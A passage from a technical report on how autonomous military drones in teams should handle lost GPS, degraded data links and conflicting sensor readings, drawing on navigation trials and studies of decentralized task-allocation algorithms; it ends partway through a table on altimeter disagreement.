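For the middle aircraft, b is 0.0098 metres per second squared, so t is about 319 seconds, or 5.3 minutes. The aircraft with the worst accelerometer leaves after 2.4 minutes and the one with the best after about 24 minutes.

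The 24-minute figure lies outside the formula's ten-minute range. Including the Schuler term raises it to about 29 minutes, and the error peaks at roughly 640 metres before shrinking. If the bias were below 0.04 thousandths of g, this error alone would never trigger the rule. Other errors would shorten all of these times. For example, with an added gyroscope drift of 1 degree per hour in the same direction as the accelerometer error, the middle aircraft departs after just under four and a half minutes.

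The word "may" in the rule is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify a probability. The software can't measure its own position error, so it calculates how large the error is likely to be. If the standard deviation of the bias is one thousandth of g, an aircraft whose vendor triggers the rule at one standard deviation leaves after 5.3 minutes, while one whose vendor triggers it at two leaves after 3.8 minutes. Both comply with the rule as written. A buyer has to specify the probability and check that the actual error stays within the calculated bound that often, a property navigation engineers call integrity. ESA's *Final Presentation NAVISP EL1-073* (2026) describes a project to develop a positioning-integrity concept for drones.

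Aircraft running identical software therefore leave at very different times after losing GPS, depending on their hardware. This is sensible, because an aircraft with better sensors ought to stay longer. Each aircraft's behaviour is repeatable, and it stays within its limit as long as its error estimate is sound. But to predict when an aircraft will leave, a pilot needs to know the figure for that aircraft, such as about five minutes after losing GPS. A pilot who knew only the 500-metre rule would be badly surprised if one drone in a formation turned for home after two minutes and another stayed for nearly half an hour.

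Printing one number per aircraft type in a manual would only partly fix this. While GPS works, the software can estimate the accelerometer's bias and subtract most of it. Only the remaining bias matters, and it depends on the flight so far. On the recorded Cessna survey flights used in *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026), the inertial position error at the start of the test windows ranged from 92 to 2,203 metres, even with a high-grade inertial system.

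A buyer would probably do better to keep the error rule and show the crew the estimated time remaining for each aircraft than to choose a simpler rule, such as "leave after two minutes without GPS". If the link then fails too, the pilot still has the last estimate. Under the simpler rule, all three aircraft would leave together, and any crew could foresee it. But the best-equipped aircraft would lose more than 20 minutes of useful patrol, and an aircraft whose sensor was worse than its data sheet could break the 500-metre limit before the two minutes ran out.

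### The innovation test

Most navigation software combines sensor readings in a Kalman filter, a program that forecasts the aircraft's position and motion, then corrects the forecast with each new measurement. The difference between measurement and forecast is called the innovation. García Samartín and colleagues use it in their filter to give inconsistent measurements less weight or reject them.

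In one dimension, the filter divides the innovation by the spread it would expect if everything were working:

z = (measured − forecast) / √(σ_f² + σ_m²),

where σ_f and σ_m are the standard deviations of the forecast and the measurement. Suppose these are 20 metres for the forecast and 5 for GPS, which makes the expected spread 20.6 metres. A GPS position 70 metres from the forecast then scores 3.4. A filter that rejects anything above 3 will discard it.

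Raising that threshold reduces false alarms but misses more errors. If the errors follow a bell curve, 0.27 per cent of good measurements score above 3. At one measurement a second, that is about ten false alarms an hour. A threshold of 5 cuts them to about one every three weeks. If GPS is wrong by 80 metres, however, the filter accepts about 19 per cent of those measurements at a threshold of 3 and 87 per cent at a threshold of 5. Real GPS errors include more large outliers than a bell curve does, so actual false-alarm rates are likely to be higher.

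Designers can reduce the effect of false alarms by requiring several rejections in a row before the software changes mode. This also delays the response to a real fault.

The test is weakest against an error that builds up slowly. Each accepted measurement shifts the next forecast a little, so the difference between measurement and forecast can stay small while the estimated position drifts far from the true one. Detecting this requires a comparison over a longer period with a source that GPS has not been correcting. Inside GNSS's *Resilient Navigation Alternatives for GNSS-Denied Environments* describes an autopilot that looks for possibly compromised sources and prioritizes others, though the same problem arises whenever sensors disagree.

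On a CCA, flight autonomy sends the aircraft's position to the mission software, so the mission vendor will often have to use the aircraft maker's filter and threshold. Moving the same mission software to another airframe could therefore change how often it enters a degraded mode, even if both aircraft carried identical sensors.

### When GPS comes back

The return of a GPS position isn't enough reason to use it, because the signal may be false or may vanish again two seconds later. Software should usually wait for an unbroken run of consistent measurements, but the innovation test gives little help after a long gap because the forecast has become so uncertain. If the forecast's standard deviation has grown to 500 metres, a GPS position that is 1.4 kilometres out will pass a threshold of 3 standard deviations. An independent fix, such as a camera image matched to a map, is a much better check.

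An overconfident filter causes the opposite problem. Suppose it estimates a standard deviation of 20 metres for its position when the aircraft has drifted 300 metres. Every correct GPS position then scores above 14, and the filter may keep rejecting good data until something resets it. Tests that remove GPS without restoring it will miss this problem.

Accepting the new position immediately can also cause problems. If the estimate has drifted 400 metres to one side, the correction shifts the aircraft's estimated position by 400 metres without any matching movement of the aircraft. The mission autonomy software may then calculate that the aircraft is outside its patrol area and start a return to base, or that it has missed a waypoint and must go back. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (Amiri, 2026), a study of a simulated drone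 called Phoenix, notes that abrupt switching between sources can disrupt both the position estimate and the continuity of control.

Designers can feed in the correction gradually. Spreading 400 metres over a minute requires a sideways speed of 6.7 metres per second, which an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second can achieve by changing course about 2 degrees. During that minute, however, the aircraft steers by a position that the software has already identified as probably wrong. Checks on boundaries and on distance from other aircraft should use the corrected position at once, so the specification has to state which position each function uses.

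Leaving and returning also need separate limits. If an aircraft leaves when its estimated error exceeds 500 metres and returns as soon as the error drops below 500, a fluctuating signal could make it turn round repeatedly. Requiring the error to stay below, say, 100 metres for a full minute before the aircraft returns would prevent most of these reversals.

If GPS returns when an aircraft is already on its way home, either resuming its task or continuing home is defensible. Continuing home until an operator orders otherwise seems the better default, because the crew will probably have planned the rest of the mission without the aircraft by then.

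### Fallbacks and what disables them

After GPS is lost, inertial navigation is useful only for a limited time because its position error keeps growing. To stop that growth, the aircraft has to match something it can sense to something whose location it has stored.

| Fallback | What the aircraft compares | What disables or weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Camera images with a stored map, or each image with the one before | Cloud, fog, featureless ground or water, an outdated map |
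| Terrain | Measured ground height with an elevation map | Flat land, open sea, loss of the sensor that measures height above ground |
| Magnetic field | Small local variations in the Earth's field with a magnetic map | A poor map, a region with little variation, magnetism from the aircraft itself |
| Radio ranging | Distances to transmitters with their known locations | Loss of or interference with the transmitters, too few in range |

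Matching camera images to a map gives an actual position. Comparing each image only with the previous one measures movement, so the position error builds up. García Samartín and colleagues consider vision one of the most mature alternatives to GPS, but it needs distinctive features and good visibility. According to Amiri, radio ranging also needs a validated map of existing transmitters. Other aircraft can serve as transmitters, but only if their own positions are accurate, and the distance measurements may be lost if the data link fails.

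Carrying several backups for GPS helps less when the same conditions disable them. Vision and terrain matching both fail above cloud over the open sea, so an aircraft with both is no better off there than one with neither. Magnetic navigation would still work there if someone had mapped the area well enough. A buyer who counts backups without considering where the aircraft will fly may pay for two systems that fail at the same time.

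How well some fallbacks work also depends on the route. *Optimal Trajectory Generation for Improved Magnetic Navigation* (2026) points out that a straight path through an area where the magnetic field hardly varies may provide too little information to correct the drift. Mission software could choose a less direct route where the field varies more. That would improve the drone's position estimate, but a pilot who expected it to fly straight home would see it leave the direct route for no obvious reason. Crews need to practise with any product that does this.

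### Recent trials

Much of the recent flight testing concerns magnetic navigation. In June 2026 Honeywell and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, flew a magnetic system on an Embraer 170 jet between Puget Sound and southern Alaska. Harper (2026) reports in *DIU, Honeywell Aerospace flight-test quantum sensing technology for aircraft navigation* that after 4 hours and 23 minutes over the ocean without GPS, the system's position was 89 per cent more accurate than that of traditional backup methods. The flight covered three Schuler cycles, which makes it a more serious test than most. However, the announcement gave only the percentage, so the size of the remaining error is unclear. If the backup had drifted 10 kilometres, an 89 per cent improvement would still leave an error of 1.1 kilometres. The system showed its position to human pilots on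 tablets, so the flight did not test how autonomous software would act on it. Honeywell planned a further test on a C-17 transport before the end of the year.

Other trials do report position errors as distances. SandboxAQ and the Airbus unit Acubed tested SandboxAQ's magnetic navigation system, AQNav, on a Beechcraft Baron light aircraft. Acubed's *Magnetic Navigation at Scale* describes a nationwide campaign over varied terrain. Sensors and Systems reports the company's statement that AQNav always beat unaided inertial navigation on flights of more than two hours, and that its best accuracy in a one-hour flight was under 74 metres. A best result can't serve as a planning figure. *Optimal Trajectory Generation for Improved Magnetic Navigation* cites an earlier experiment with an error of about 13 metres over an hour, flown 300 metres above the ground with high-resolution maps and carefully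 calibrated sensors. Magnetic navigation would be harder for a combat drone at several kilometres, because local variations in the magnetic field fade with height.

*Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* used recordings from two flights near Ottawa, made at 800 metres about 18 months apart. The magnetic map differed from the measured field by a little over 3 nanotesla. Replaying recordings gives every algorithm the same inputs, which is ideal for comparing them. However, it can't show what happens when a wrong position estimate makes the aircraft turn, because the recorded flight path is fixed.

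Lumberjack, a one-way attack drone made by Northrop Grumman, is closer to the aircraft that mission autonomy will fly. D'Urso (2026) reports in *Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ Explain How Lumberjack Is Preparing for GPS-Denied Operations* that it flew with AQNav in a GPS-denied test in the summer of 2026. The flight came one month after the companies set the objective, according to Seapower Magazine's *Northrop Grumman’s Lumberjack Proves Quantum-Enabled Flight Capabilities* (2026). SandboxAQ (2026) adds that the drone combined magnetic and visual navigation and that engineers installed the software in less than an hour. Its announcement does not state the accuracy, the duration or what the drone did differently without GPS.

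Northrop Grumman is preparing to test several Lumberjacks with an undisclosed branch of the US military, according to Shephard's *US military plans multi-UAV trials with Northrop Grumman quantum-navigated Lumberjack*, published in October. Flying several nominally identical drones together could show how much their position errors differ under the same conditions. For that, the testers would have to record each drone's true position, its estimated position and its own estimate of the error.

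Some tests withhold GPS too briefly to challenge the software much. *BLENDS* (2026) used drone flights in Israel's Ramon Crater with a cheap inertial sensor and removed GPS for 10 seconds at a time. Even an accelerometer bias of 5 thousandths of g adds only about 2.5 metres of position error in that time. This may be a fair test of a method for bridging short gaps, but it would never trigger a mission rule with a 500-metre limit. García Samartín and colleagues came closer to testing a complete system by connecting their navigation computers to a flight simulator, so that the estimated position affected where the simulated aircraft went next. They found visual navigation feasible as a supplement on small drones, and identified its handling of misleading visual data as a main weakness.

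The Phoenix study also closed that loop, entirely in software. Amiri simulated a small two-motor drone that takes off vertically, and flew it along a 2.4-kilometre route near Boulder, Colorado, with GPS disabled throughout. The drone navigated by inertial sensors, a magnetometer for heading, a barometer for height and an airspeed sensor. In three full runs between 4 and 6 November 2026, it landed 21.6, 7.3 and 31.6 metres from its target. The third run failed because it exceeded the 25-metre limit.

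That third run shows that a system's data can agree closely even when its position estimate is wrong. About 400 seconds into the flight, the software estimated that the drone was half a metre from its target, but it was actually 24 metres away. By touchdown the position error had reached 29.7 metres. Yet in 95 per cent of cases the drone's predicted movement differed from its own sensor-based estimate by no more than 1.3 centimetres, and all 4,455 data packets passed their 14 consistency checks. Every part of the system was using the same wrong position, and nothing on board could have revealed the error. A rule such as "leave when the error may exceed 25 m" could have worked only if the drone had separately calculated how far it might have drifted.

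The simulation was also easier than real flight in some respects. Its inertial sensors had noise, but Amiri had switched off the simulated gyroscope drift, removing the error that grows with the cube of time. The drone also started with a wind estimate from the same weather model that supplied wind to the simulator. A real forecast can easily be wrong by a metre per second, and a drone relying on airspeed and that forecast could drift more than 400 metres in a flight of this length.

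Amiri acknowledges the study's limits. The three runs took place under different conditions, so their spread doesn't measure repeatability, and the reason the third was worse is unknown. The study didn't include a comparison with a simpler navigation system. The drone never switched to forward flight on its wing, and GPS never came back. The design includes degraded, failsafe and emergency modes, but they were not implemented, so the drone had no other behaviour to switch to when its position went wrong.

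## Collapse of the data link

The Phoenix drone flew alone, so no other aircraft acted on its wrong position. CCAs will fly in teams, and their mission autonomy relies on messages for the operator's orders, teammates' positions, the objects teammates have detected and the tasks they have claimed. When the link fails, each aircraft can still fly safely, but the aircraft make decisions from different information.

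### Five kinds of failure

| Condition | What happens to messages | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | They arrive late | An aircraft follows an order the operator has since replaced |
| Loss | Some never arrive | The sender plans as if its teammate had received them |
| Low capacity | The software produces more than the link can carry | Products drop or delay different messages |
| Split team | They pass within each group but not between groups | Both groups take the same task, or neither does |
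| Lost link | None arrive | The team plans as if a silent aircraft had crashed, or as if it were still working |

A complete loss of the data link is often easier to handle than a partial one, because a timer can detect it. Suppose the software sends the aircraft back to base after 60 seconds without a message. If one message gets through every 50 seconds, the timer keeps resetting and the aircraft never turns back, even though it has missed most of its orders.

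A link can also fail in one direction. If an aircraft can receive but not transmit, the operator sees a lost link and expects the aircraft to return. The aircraft is still receiving messages, so it continues its patrol. Designers can reduce this problem by having every message include the number of the last message received from the other side. The aircraft can then detect that its own reports aren't arriving.

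### A message budget

Suppose eight aircraft each send a 100-byte report of their own position and motion ten times a second. Each also sends fifty 200-byte tracks, which are estimates of where detected objects are and how they are moving, once a second. With 8 bits to a byte, the team produces

- own-state reports: 8 × 100 × 8 × 10 = 64,000 bits per second
- tracks: 8 × 50 × 200 × 8 = 640,000 bits per second

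The total is 704 kbit/s, before any allowance for packet headers, encryption or repeats.

If the whole team has only 10 kbit/s to share and the software queues every message and sends them in order, the queue grows by 694 kbit each second. A position report produced ten seconds after the collapse would wait nearly 12 minutes. The software therefore has to discard most of its messages, and the vendor has to decide which ones to discard.

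Cutting own-state reports to one a second reduces them to 6.4 kbit/s. The remaining 3.6 kbit/s can carry about two tracks a second for the entire team, down from 400.

Suppose all eight aircraft are tracking the same fifty objects. Product A sends updates on all fifty in turn, so each object is updated about every 22 seconds. In that time an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second travels 5.6 kilometres. Product B updates only the four objects nearest the team, each about every two seconds, and the team relies on each aircraft's own sensors for the other 46.

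In a mixed team, an aircraft running B may be the only one to detect a new object. If the object is fifth nearest, B never sends it, and the teammates running A have no record of it. If an aircraft running A had detected it, that aircraft would have sent the track when its turn came.

Receivers can also differ in how long they keep tracks that aren't updated. A product that deletes tracks after 10 seconds without an update will hold only about 22 of the 50 objects that A sends in rotation, while one that keeps them for a minute will hold all 50, many of them in the wrong place. The two products could receive the same messages and give different answers about whether a route is clear. A standard message format doesn't prevent this, so a buyer also needs to specify which messages go first and how long received data remains usable.

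### Stale positions

When a teammate's reports stop, software can assume that the teammate continues at its last known velocity. If the teammate can accelerate sideways at up to a, its estimated position may be wrong by as much as ½at² after t seconds. At 3 g, or 29.4 metres per second squared, the uncertainty is about 15 metres after one second, 370 metres after 5 and 1,470 metres after 10. The same formula gives the position error from an accelerometer bias, but the acceleration there is much smaller.

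The formula gives an upper bound on the position error, and a real turn comes close to it. An aircraft that holds a 3 g turn at 200 metres per second will be about 1,385 metres from its predicted position after 10 seconds. Beyond about 27 seconds the bound is too pessimistic, because an aircraft at that speed couldn't get that far from its predicted position.

Suppose two products both have to stay at least 500 metres from their teammates. After 10 seconds without data from a teammate, one moves out to nearly 2 kilometres to allow for any turn the teammate could make. The other assumes the teammate is flying straight and stays at 500 metres, so a pilot watching the formation would see only one of the two aircraft drift away.

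A rule agreed before take-off can reduce the uncertainty. If every aircraft limited itself to half a g from the moment its reports stopped getting through, the uncertainty after 10 seconds would be about 245 metres. But an aircraft can apply the limit only after detecting that its reports aren't arriving, and detection takes time and requires some kind of acknowledgement.

The pattern of losses matters as well as the average. Suppose each of eight aircraft sends its teammates one report a second, and the link drops half of them. If each loss is independent, a receiver has missed the last five reports from a given teammate 1 time in 32. On average, that is fewer than two of the 56 sender-receiver pairs at any moment. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) also models losses that come in bursts. With its settings and the same 50 per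 cent average, a link that drops one message has a 90 per cent chance of dropping the next. About 18 of the 56 pairs would then have missed five in a row. A test requirement for "50 per cent loss" is therefore incomplete without the burst length.

### Limits on agreement

Better protocols can't remove the problem entirely. In the two generals problem, which *Common knowledge revisited* credits to Gray, two generals will win only if they attack together, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send. The first general proposes attacking at dawn, but he can't safely attack until he knows the proposal arrived, so the second sends an acknowledgement. The second general then can't be sure the acknowledgement arrived, so that needs acknowledging too, and so on.

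Adding more acknowledgements doesn't help. Suppose some protocol worked, and take the version that needs the fewest messages. The general who sends the last message expects no reply, so he attacks whether or not it arrives. For the protocol to be safe, the other general must do the same. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the protocol used as few as possible. That leaves only a protocol with no messages, which can't work because the generals began without a plan.

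Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, proved that two generals need common knowledge to coordinate an attack. Each must know about the attack, know that the other knows, know that the other knows this, and so on without end. They also showed that if messages may fail to arrive, sending them can't create common knowledge that wouldn't have existed without them. Aircraft can have common knowledge of a rule loaded into all of them before take-off, but not of a new plan sent over a failing link.

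The theorem rules out certainty, but a team can still make agreement highly likely. If a link loses half its messages at random, ten copies of an order will all be lost 1 time in 1,024. With the burst losses above, ten copies sent one after another would all be lost about 1 time in 5. It may be better to use a second radio or, if the order can wait, to spread the copies out over time.

A split team faces a related limit, which database engineers call the CAP theorem. If two halves of a network can't communicate, the system can keep responding to requests on both sides or guarantee that both sides have the same data, but not both. Suppose a team of eight aircraft splits into two groups of four, and both groups detect a new object that needs inspection. If each group sends an aircraft, two will arrive, but if each waits for the other to agree, neither will send one until the link recovers.

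The better choice depends on the task. Inspecting something twice wastes fuel, while two aircraft taking the same landing slot could collide. A buyer can reasonably let groups duplicate searches but require confirmed ownership for landing slots. Dividing the area in advance, with four aircraft responsible for the north and four for the south, avoids most duplicates without a link, but it leaves tasks in the north undone if the aircraft assigned there have gone home.

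Aircraft that follow the same rule also need the same inputs to reach the same decision. Under the rule "the nearest aircraft goes", two aircraft will reach different decisions if each has an old position for the other. The rule "the lowest-numbered aircraft assigned to this sector goes" is less efficient, but aircraft can apply it without exchanging positions. Standard lost-link services could define such rules in a form that every vendor implements.

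### Sharing tasks by auction

Aircraft can divide up tasks by negotiating as long as the data link works some of the time. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced a widely used method, the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA). Each aircraft bids on individual tasks and compares bids with the others, without a central auctioneer.

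Suppose two aircraft are on a straight line, Aircraft 1 at kilometre 0 and Aircraft 2 at kilometre 6. Task X is at kilometre 4 and task Y at kilometre −5. Each task is worth 100 points, minus one point for every kilometre an aircraft flies before reaching it.

Each aircraft first builds a bundle, its own ordered list of tasks. It picks the task that adds the most points, then the next best given what it has already chosen, and continues until it reaches a set maximum. Both aircraft pick X first. Aircraft 1 would then have to turn round and fly 9 kilometres to Y, for a total of 13 kilometres, so it bids 87 for Y.

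| | Aircraft 1 | Aircraft 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bid for X | 96 | 98 |
| Bid for Y, after X | 87 | 89 |
| Bid for Y once Aircraft 1 has lost X | 95 | 89 |

The aircraft then exchange their bids. Each keeps a table of the highest bid so far for every task and which aircraft made it. Aircraft 1 has lost X. It must drop X and every task it added afterwards, because its bids for those tasks assumed that it would fly to X first. It rebuilds its bundle and bids 95 for Y, which is 5 kilometres away if it flies there directly. Aircraft 2 drops Y, and each task ends up with the aircraft that started closer to it.

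If the messages from Aircraft 2 never arrive, Aircraft 1 keeps both tasks. Aircraft 2 receives bids lower than its own and also keeps both, so both aircraft fly to X and then to Y.

Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011), in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, report that CBBA guarantees at least half the best possible score, and that earlier experiments found it within 93 per cent of the best. But the original version needed all the aircraft to exchange bids in synchronised rounds, so one silent aircraft could hold up the team. Their asynchronous version, ACBBA, lets each aircraft place and compare bids on its own schedule. An aircraft also repeats its winning bid when it receives a lower one, so a single lost message does little harm if the repeat gets through.

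Without rounds, an aircraft needs another way to determine that the negotiation has finished. In ACBBA, it treats its bundle as settled once it has received nothing relevant for longer than a set interval. This is sensible on a working link. Johnson and colleagues found that the interval hardly depended on the number of tasks or aircraft, though they warn that other communication constraints could change it. On a dead link, however, the aircraft also receives nothing, so it cannot distinguish a lost link from agreement. The software needs a separate check that the link is alive, or it may begin a disputed task without detecting the dispute.

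Negotiation also uses capacity. In one of their simulations, eight agents sharing out 35 tasks sent 956 messages, most of them within about a tenth of a second. At 50 bytes each, the messages would total 382 kbit. With own-state reports taking 6.4 kbit/s of the 10 kbit/s link, sending them would take 106 seconds. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second travels 21 kilometres in that time, so its early bids would be badly out of date before the auction ended.

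### Experiments with lost messages

*Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments* (Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge, 2020) compared six auctions with a central auctioneer, in simulation and on real quadrotors. Many performed similarly with perfect communication but degraded differently as messages were lost. Some duplicate visits occurred because a robot received its award and set off, but the auctioneer never got its acknowledgement and visited the place too. Repeating the winners' names in later rounds was an easy way to improve the results.

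The best method for allocating tasks among robots depends on the task as well as the link. *Experimental Comparison of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms Under Imperfect Communication* (Nayak, Yeotikar and colleagues, 2020) tested five methods that work without an auctioneer. When the link was good, ACBBA generally gave the shortest routes to known targets. When the link was poor and the robots also had to search for the targets, a simpler method that auctions one task at a time was generally preferable.

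The 2026 benchmark by Lott and Honary is more useful for judging predictability because it measured agreement separately from mission performance. They simulated four robots visiting ten known targets on a 19-by-19 grid. In the agreement test, the robots stayed still and negotiated for up to 500 rounds. A plan counted as complete if each target appeared on exactly one robot's route, and as stable if it then stayed the same for a set number of rounds. In the mission test, the robots replanned as they moved, under 24 kinds of degraded communication.

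| Method | How the robots coordinate | Complete plans at 50% loss, of 100 | Stable plans at 50% loss, of 100 | Mean longest route in degraded missions, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACBBA | Bid on bundles of tasks | 35 | 9 | 26.91 |
| PI | Compare how much each task adds to a route | 18 | 3 | 29.05 |
| DGA | Exchange team plans found by evolutionary search | 5 | 4 | 24.49 |
| HIPC | Predict teammates' plans and correct them by message | 100 | 100 | 25.12 |
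| DMCHBA | Each solve the same assignment problem | 100 | 100 | 24.78 |

DGA almost never reached an agreed plan at 50 per cent loss, yet the longest route travelled by any robot was shorter with DGA than with the other methods. The length of that route is a rough measure of how quickly a team finishes. Differences between the tests help explain these results. In the agreement test, a robot could use a teammate's DGA plan only after receiving every fragment of it. In the mission test, the robots kept replanning until they had visited every target, so a disagreement led to some extra travel. DGA would therefore rank first on mission time alone, but probably near the bottom for a controller who has to know which drone is going where.

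DMCHBA's perfect score in the agreement test also needs careful interpretation, because message loss couldn't affect it. DMCHBA robots send no bids. Each one works out the whole team's assignment from the positions and targets it has, and the test gave every robot identical data. In the degraded missions, where robots learned about each other through messages that might not arrive, DMCHBA teams made about 1.7 redundant visits per mission, compared with 1.35 for HIPC and DGA. This is good evidence for agreeing on rules beforehand, and also for checking that the aircraft have the same inputs when they apply them.

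Settings that work well on a good data link can perform poorly when the link degrades. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (Lott and Honary, 2026), a companion study, varied the maximum number of tasks in a bundle. A limit of 12 gave ACBBA and PI the least total travel with perfect communication, but a limit of 2 was best with 25 per cent loss. Keeping the limit at 12 under that loss added 14.4 per cent to ACBBA's total travel and 7.2 per cent to PI's, and lengthened the longest route by 30 and 42 per cent respectively. Long bundles probably do worse because they contain more claims that can go out of date. HIPC still did best with long bundles.

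A vendor might have its software shorten the bundle as the link gets worse. That could save fuel, but it would also change how the team divides its work at some level of loss that the crew can't see. A test should therefore use the settings the vendor will ship, including any automatic changes.

When almost no messages get through, negotiation may not be worth attempting. *Development of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms for Multi-Agent Systems*, a University of Maryland thesis, reports that existing methods perform poorly under these conditions. It proposes two "playbook" algorithms for links on which far fewer than 1 in 100 messages arrive.

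These results are better evidence of what kinds of failure to expect on a combat aircraft than of how severe they would be. Apart from the quadrotors, and flights such as those in DARPA's CODE programme, much of the evidence comes from simple simulated robots. The 2026 benchmark tested message loss but not bandwidth collapse, because its link had no capacity limit. It also exempted the messages that prevented collisions from loss. *Comparison of Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms Considering Non-Ideal Communication Factors* (Cao, Long and colleagues, 2025) includes packet loss, bit errors and delay, a better range of faults for a tester to start from.

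These comparisons gave every robot in a team the same method, which is a larger gap for a buyer with several vendors. Two products can't hold a meaningful auction if one bids in kilometres and the other in minutes. HIPC predicts what teammates will do by running its own planner for them, and it temporarily stops planning for teammates that repeatedly do something else. In a mixed team, it might soon exclude every aircraft with another company's software. Koelle wrote in *Collaborative Autonomy Meets the Real World* (2024) that vehicles from different manufacturers could not yet collaborate out of the box. He also described work on helping robots anticipate each other when communications are interrupted. In a mixed team, anticipating each other would require vendors to share either a planning rule or a reliable description of how their products make decisions.

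### Rejoining after a split

When the link returns, old messages can do as much harm as missing ones. A team that stored every message during a one-minute outage would have 42 megabits waiting. A link with exactly 704 kbit/s of capacity would never clear that backlog, because new messages already use all of that capacity. Aircraft should discard old position reports and first send their current state, completed tasks and tasks in progress.

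Finished tasks are the easiest to merge. If either group has inspected a site, both can usually remove it from their lists. But an aircraft that had also lost GPS may have inspected the wrong place, so its report should include how accurate its position estimate was at the time.

Conflicting claims need fixed rules, and ACBBA has a table of them, based on who each aircraft has recorded as the winner, the size of the bid and the time of the claim. If two aircraft each list themselves as the winner, the higher bid wins, and the lower-numbered aircraft wins a tie. If both list the same third aircraft, the newer record replaces the older one. If each lists the other, the receiver clears its entry and passes the message on so that the rest of the team can resolve the conflict.

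Rules that use timestamps depend on the aircraft's clocks. A drift of a few milliseconds is unlikely to matter, but if an aircraft has accepted a false GPS time, its clock could be many seconds fast. Its old claims would then look newer than everyone else's, so a GPS failure can corrupt the team's task list even after the data link is restored.

A sound rule can also assign tasks badly when the bids are old. Suppose Aircraft 1 bid 96 for a task before the split and Aircraft 2 bid 98. Aircraft 1 is now one kilometre from the target, and Aircraft 2 has gone elsewhere. Comparing the original bids would turn Aircraft 1 away just before it arrived. ACBBA fixes this by letting an aircraft drop its whole bundle and bid again from its current position. But if all eight aircraft do so at once, they may overload a link that has only just recovered. Letting an aircraft keep any task it will reach within,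 for example, a minute would reduce both problems.

Abandoned tasks are harder to detect than duplicates because nobody is working on them. Rantanen, Mastronarde and colleagues tested ACBBA under message loss in *Decentralized Task Allocation in Lossy Networks* (2019), and Lott and Honary cite it as evidence that losses can leave tasks unassigned as well as duplicated. This could happen, for example, if an aircraft wins a task and then crashes or goes home. Every rule in ACBBA's table responds to an incoming message, so none removes a winner that has stopped transmitting, and the other aircraft may keep treating the task as taken.

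The usual remedy is to let claims expire. If they expire after 30 seconds, an aircraft that is merely out of contact will often find a teammate at its target, but if they last ten minutes, a task may go undone for that long. Nanjanath and Gini reauction all unfinished tasks whenever a robot completes one. This recovers abandoned work without a timer, as long as a robot is still completing tasks and can announce it. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes a version of CBBA that renegotiates when a bundle changes and also at regular intervals. The regular exchanges eventually make up for missed messages, but they use capacity even when nothing has changed.

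If a link keeps failing and recovering, aircraft could swap tasks each time it drops or returns. As with GPS, the software should wait for a period of steady communication before it reconsiders tasks that aircraft have already claimed. Collision warnings and operator orders shouldn't have to wait, so the specification needs to separate messages that an aircraft acts on immediately from those that can change the plan only once the link has proved stable.

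## Failed sensors, conflicting readings and differences between aircraft

GPS and the data link supply information from outside the aircraft. Height, airspeed and the distance to obstacles come mostly from onboard sensors, which can fail without any outside interference. A fault usually reaches flight autonomy first, then affects mission autonomy through, for example, a sudden jump in reported height or a manoeuvre request that flight autonomy rejects. Mission autonomy's response depends on how the failure appears in the data, and a blocked air tube and a software bug can produce the same wrong number.

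### Six kinds of sensor failure

| Failure | What the software receives | What can catch it | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | A timer | Very little |
| Frozen value | The same number repeatedly | A count of identical readings | Smoothing that also repeats values |
| Bias | Readings wrong by a constant amount | Comparison with another sensor | The same bias in both sensors |
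| Noise | Readings that scatter more than usual | The spread over the last few seconds | Turbulence, which also adds scatter |
| Delay | Correct readings that arrive late | Time stamps from the sensor | Steady flight |
| Plausible falsehood | Wrong readings that change as real ones would | A different kind of sensor | Agreement with the software's own forecast |

Silence is the easiest sensor failure to handle, as it was with GPS and the data link, because a timer can detect it and identify which sensor has failed. The failure adds nothing false to the software's estimates, and the remaining readings are as good as before. In the other five failures, the sensor keeps sending readings, which may already have shifted the software's estimate of the aircraft's height by the time it stops using them.

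Suppose an aircraft is supposed to hold 120 metres and its altimeter sticks at 119. The software commands a gentle climb to gain the missing metre, but the reading doesn't change, so the aircraft keeps climbing. If a working altimeter's readings scatter by a few metres and are reported to a tenth of a metre, it should almost never give ten identical readings in a row, so counting repeats would catch the fault quickly. But some altimeters smooth their own output and can repeat a value in steady flight, so a limit on repeats that suits one model will cause false alarms with another.

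Averaging reduces random error but not bias. The average of 100 independent readings, each with a random error of 3 metres, has an error of about 0.3 metres, but a 20-metre bias remains 20 metres. Averaging also adds delay, which is easy to mistake for a bias. If height readings arrive half a second late, the reported height will be 10 metres too low when an aircraft is climbing at 20 metres per second. The error disappears when the aircraft levels off, so testing the altimeter only in level flight will not reveal the delay.

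### When two altimeters disagree

Suppose an aircraft has two altimeters, each with a standard error of 3 metres. One reads 120 metres and the other 95. The difference between the two readings has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or 4.24 metres, so the 25-metre gap is 5.9 standard errors. If both altimeters were working and their errors followed a bell curve, a gap that large would occur about once in 260 million comparisons.

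The software must first check that both altimeters are measuring the same height. Over a wood 25 metres tall, a laser altimeter might read 95 metres, the distance to the treetops, while a pressure altimeter corrected for ground elevation reads 120 metres, the height above the ground. If the trees don't explain the difference, something has failed, but the software can't determine which reading is wrong from these two alone.

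Vendors could reasonably respond in at least three ways. The software can take the lower reading to reduce the risk of hitting the ground, average the two, or check each against its filter's forecast, as in the innovation test for GPS. If the forecast is 117 metres with a standard deviation of 4 metres, the 120-metre reading scores 0.6 and the 95-metre reading scores 4.4. The filter therefore rejects the 95-metre reading and combines the other with its forecast to get about 119 metres.

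If the aircraft's orders are to fly at 110 metres, the three responses produce these results:

| Response | Estimated height | What the aircraft does | Final height if 120 m was right | Final height if 95 m was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
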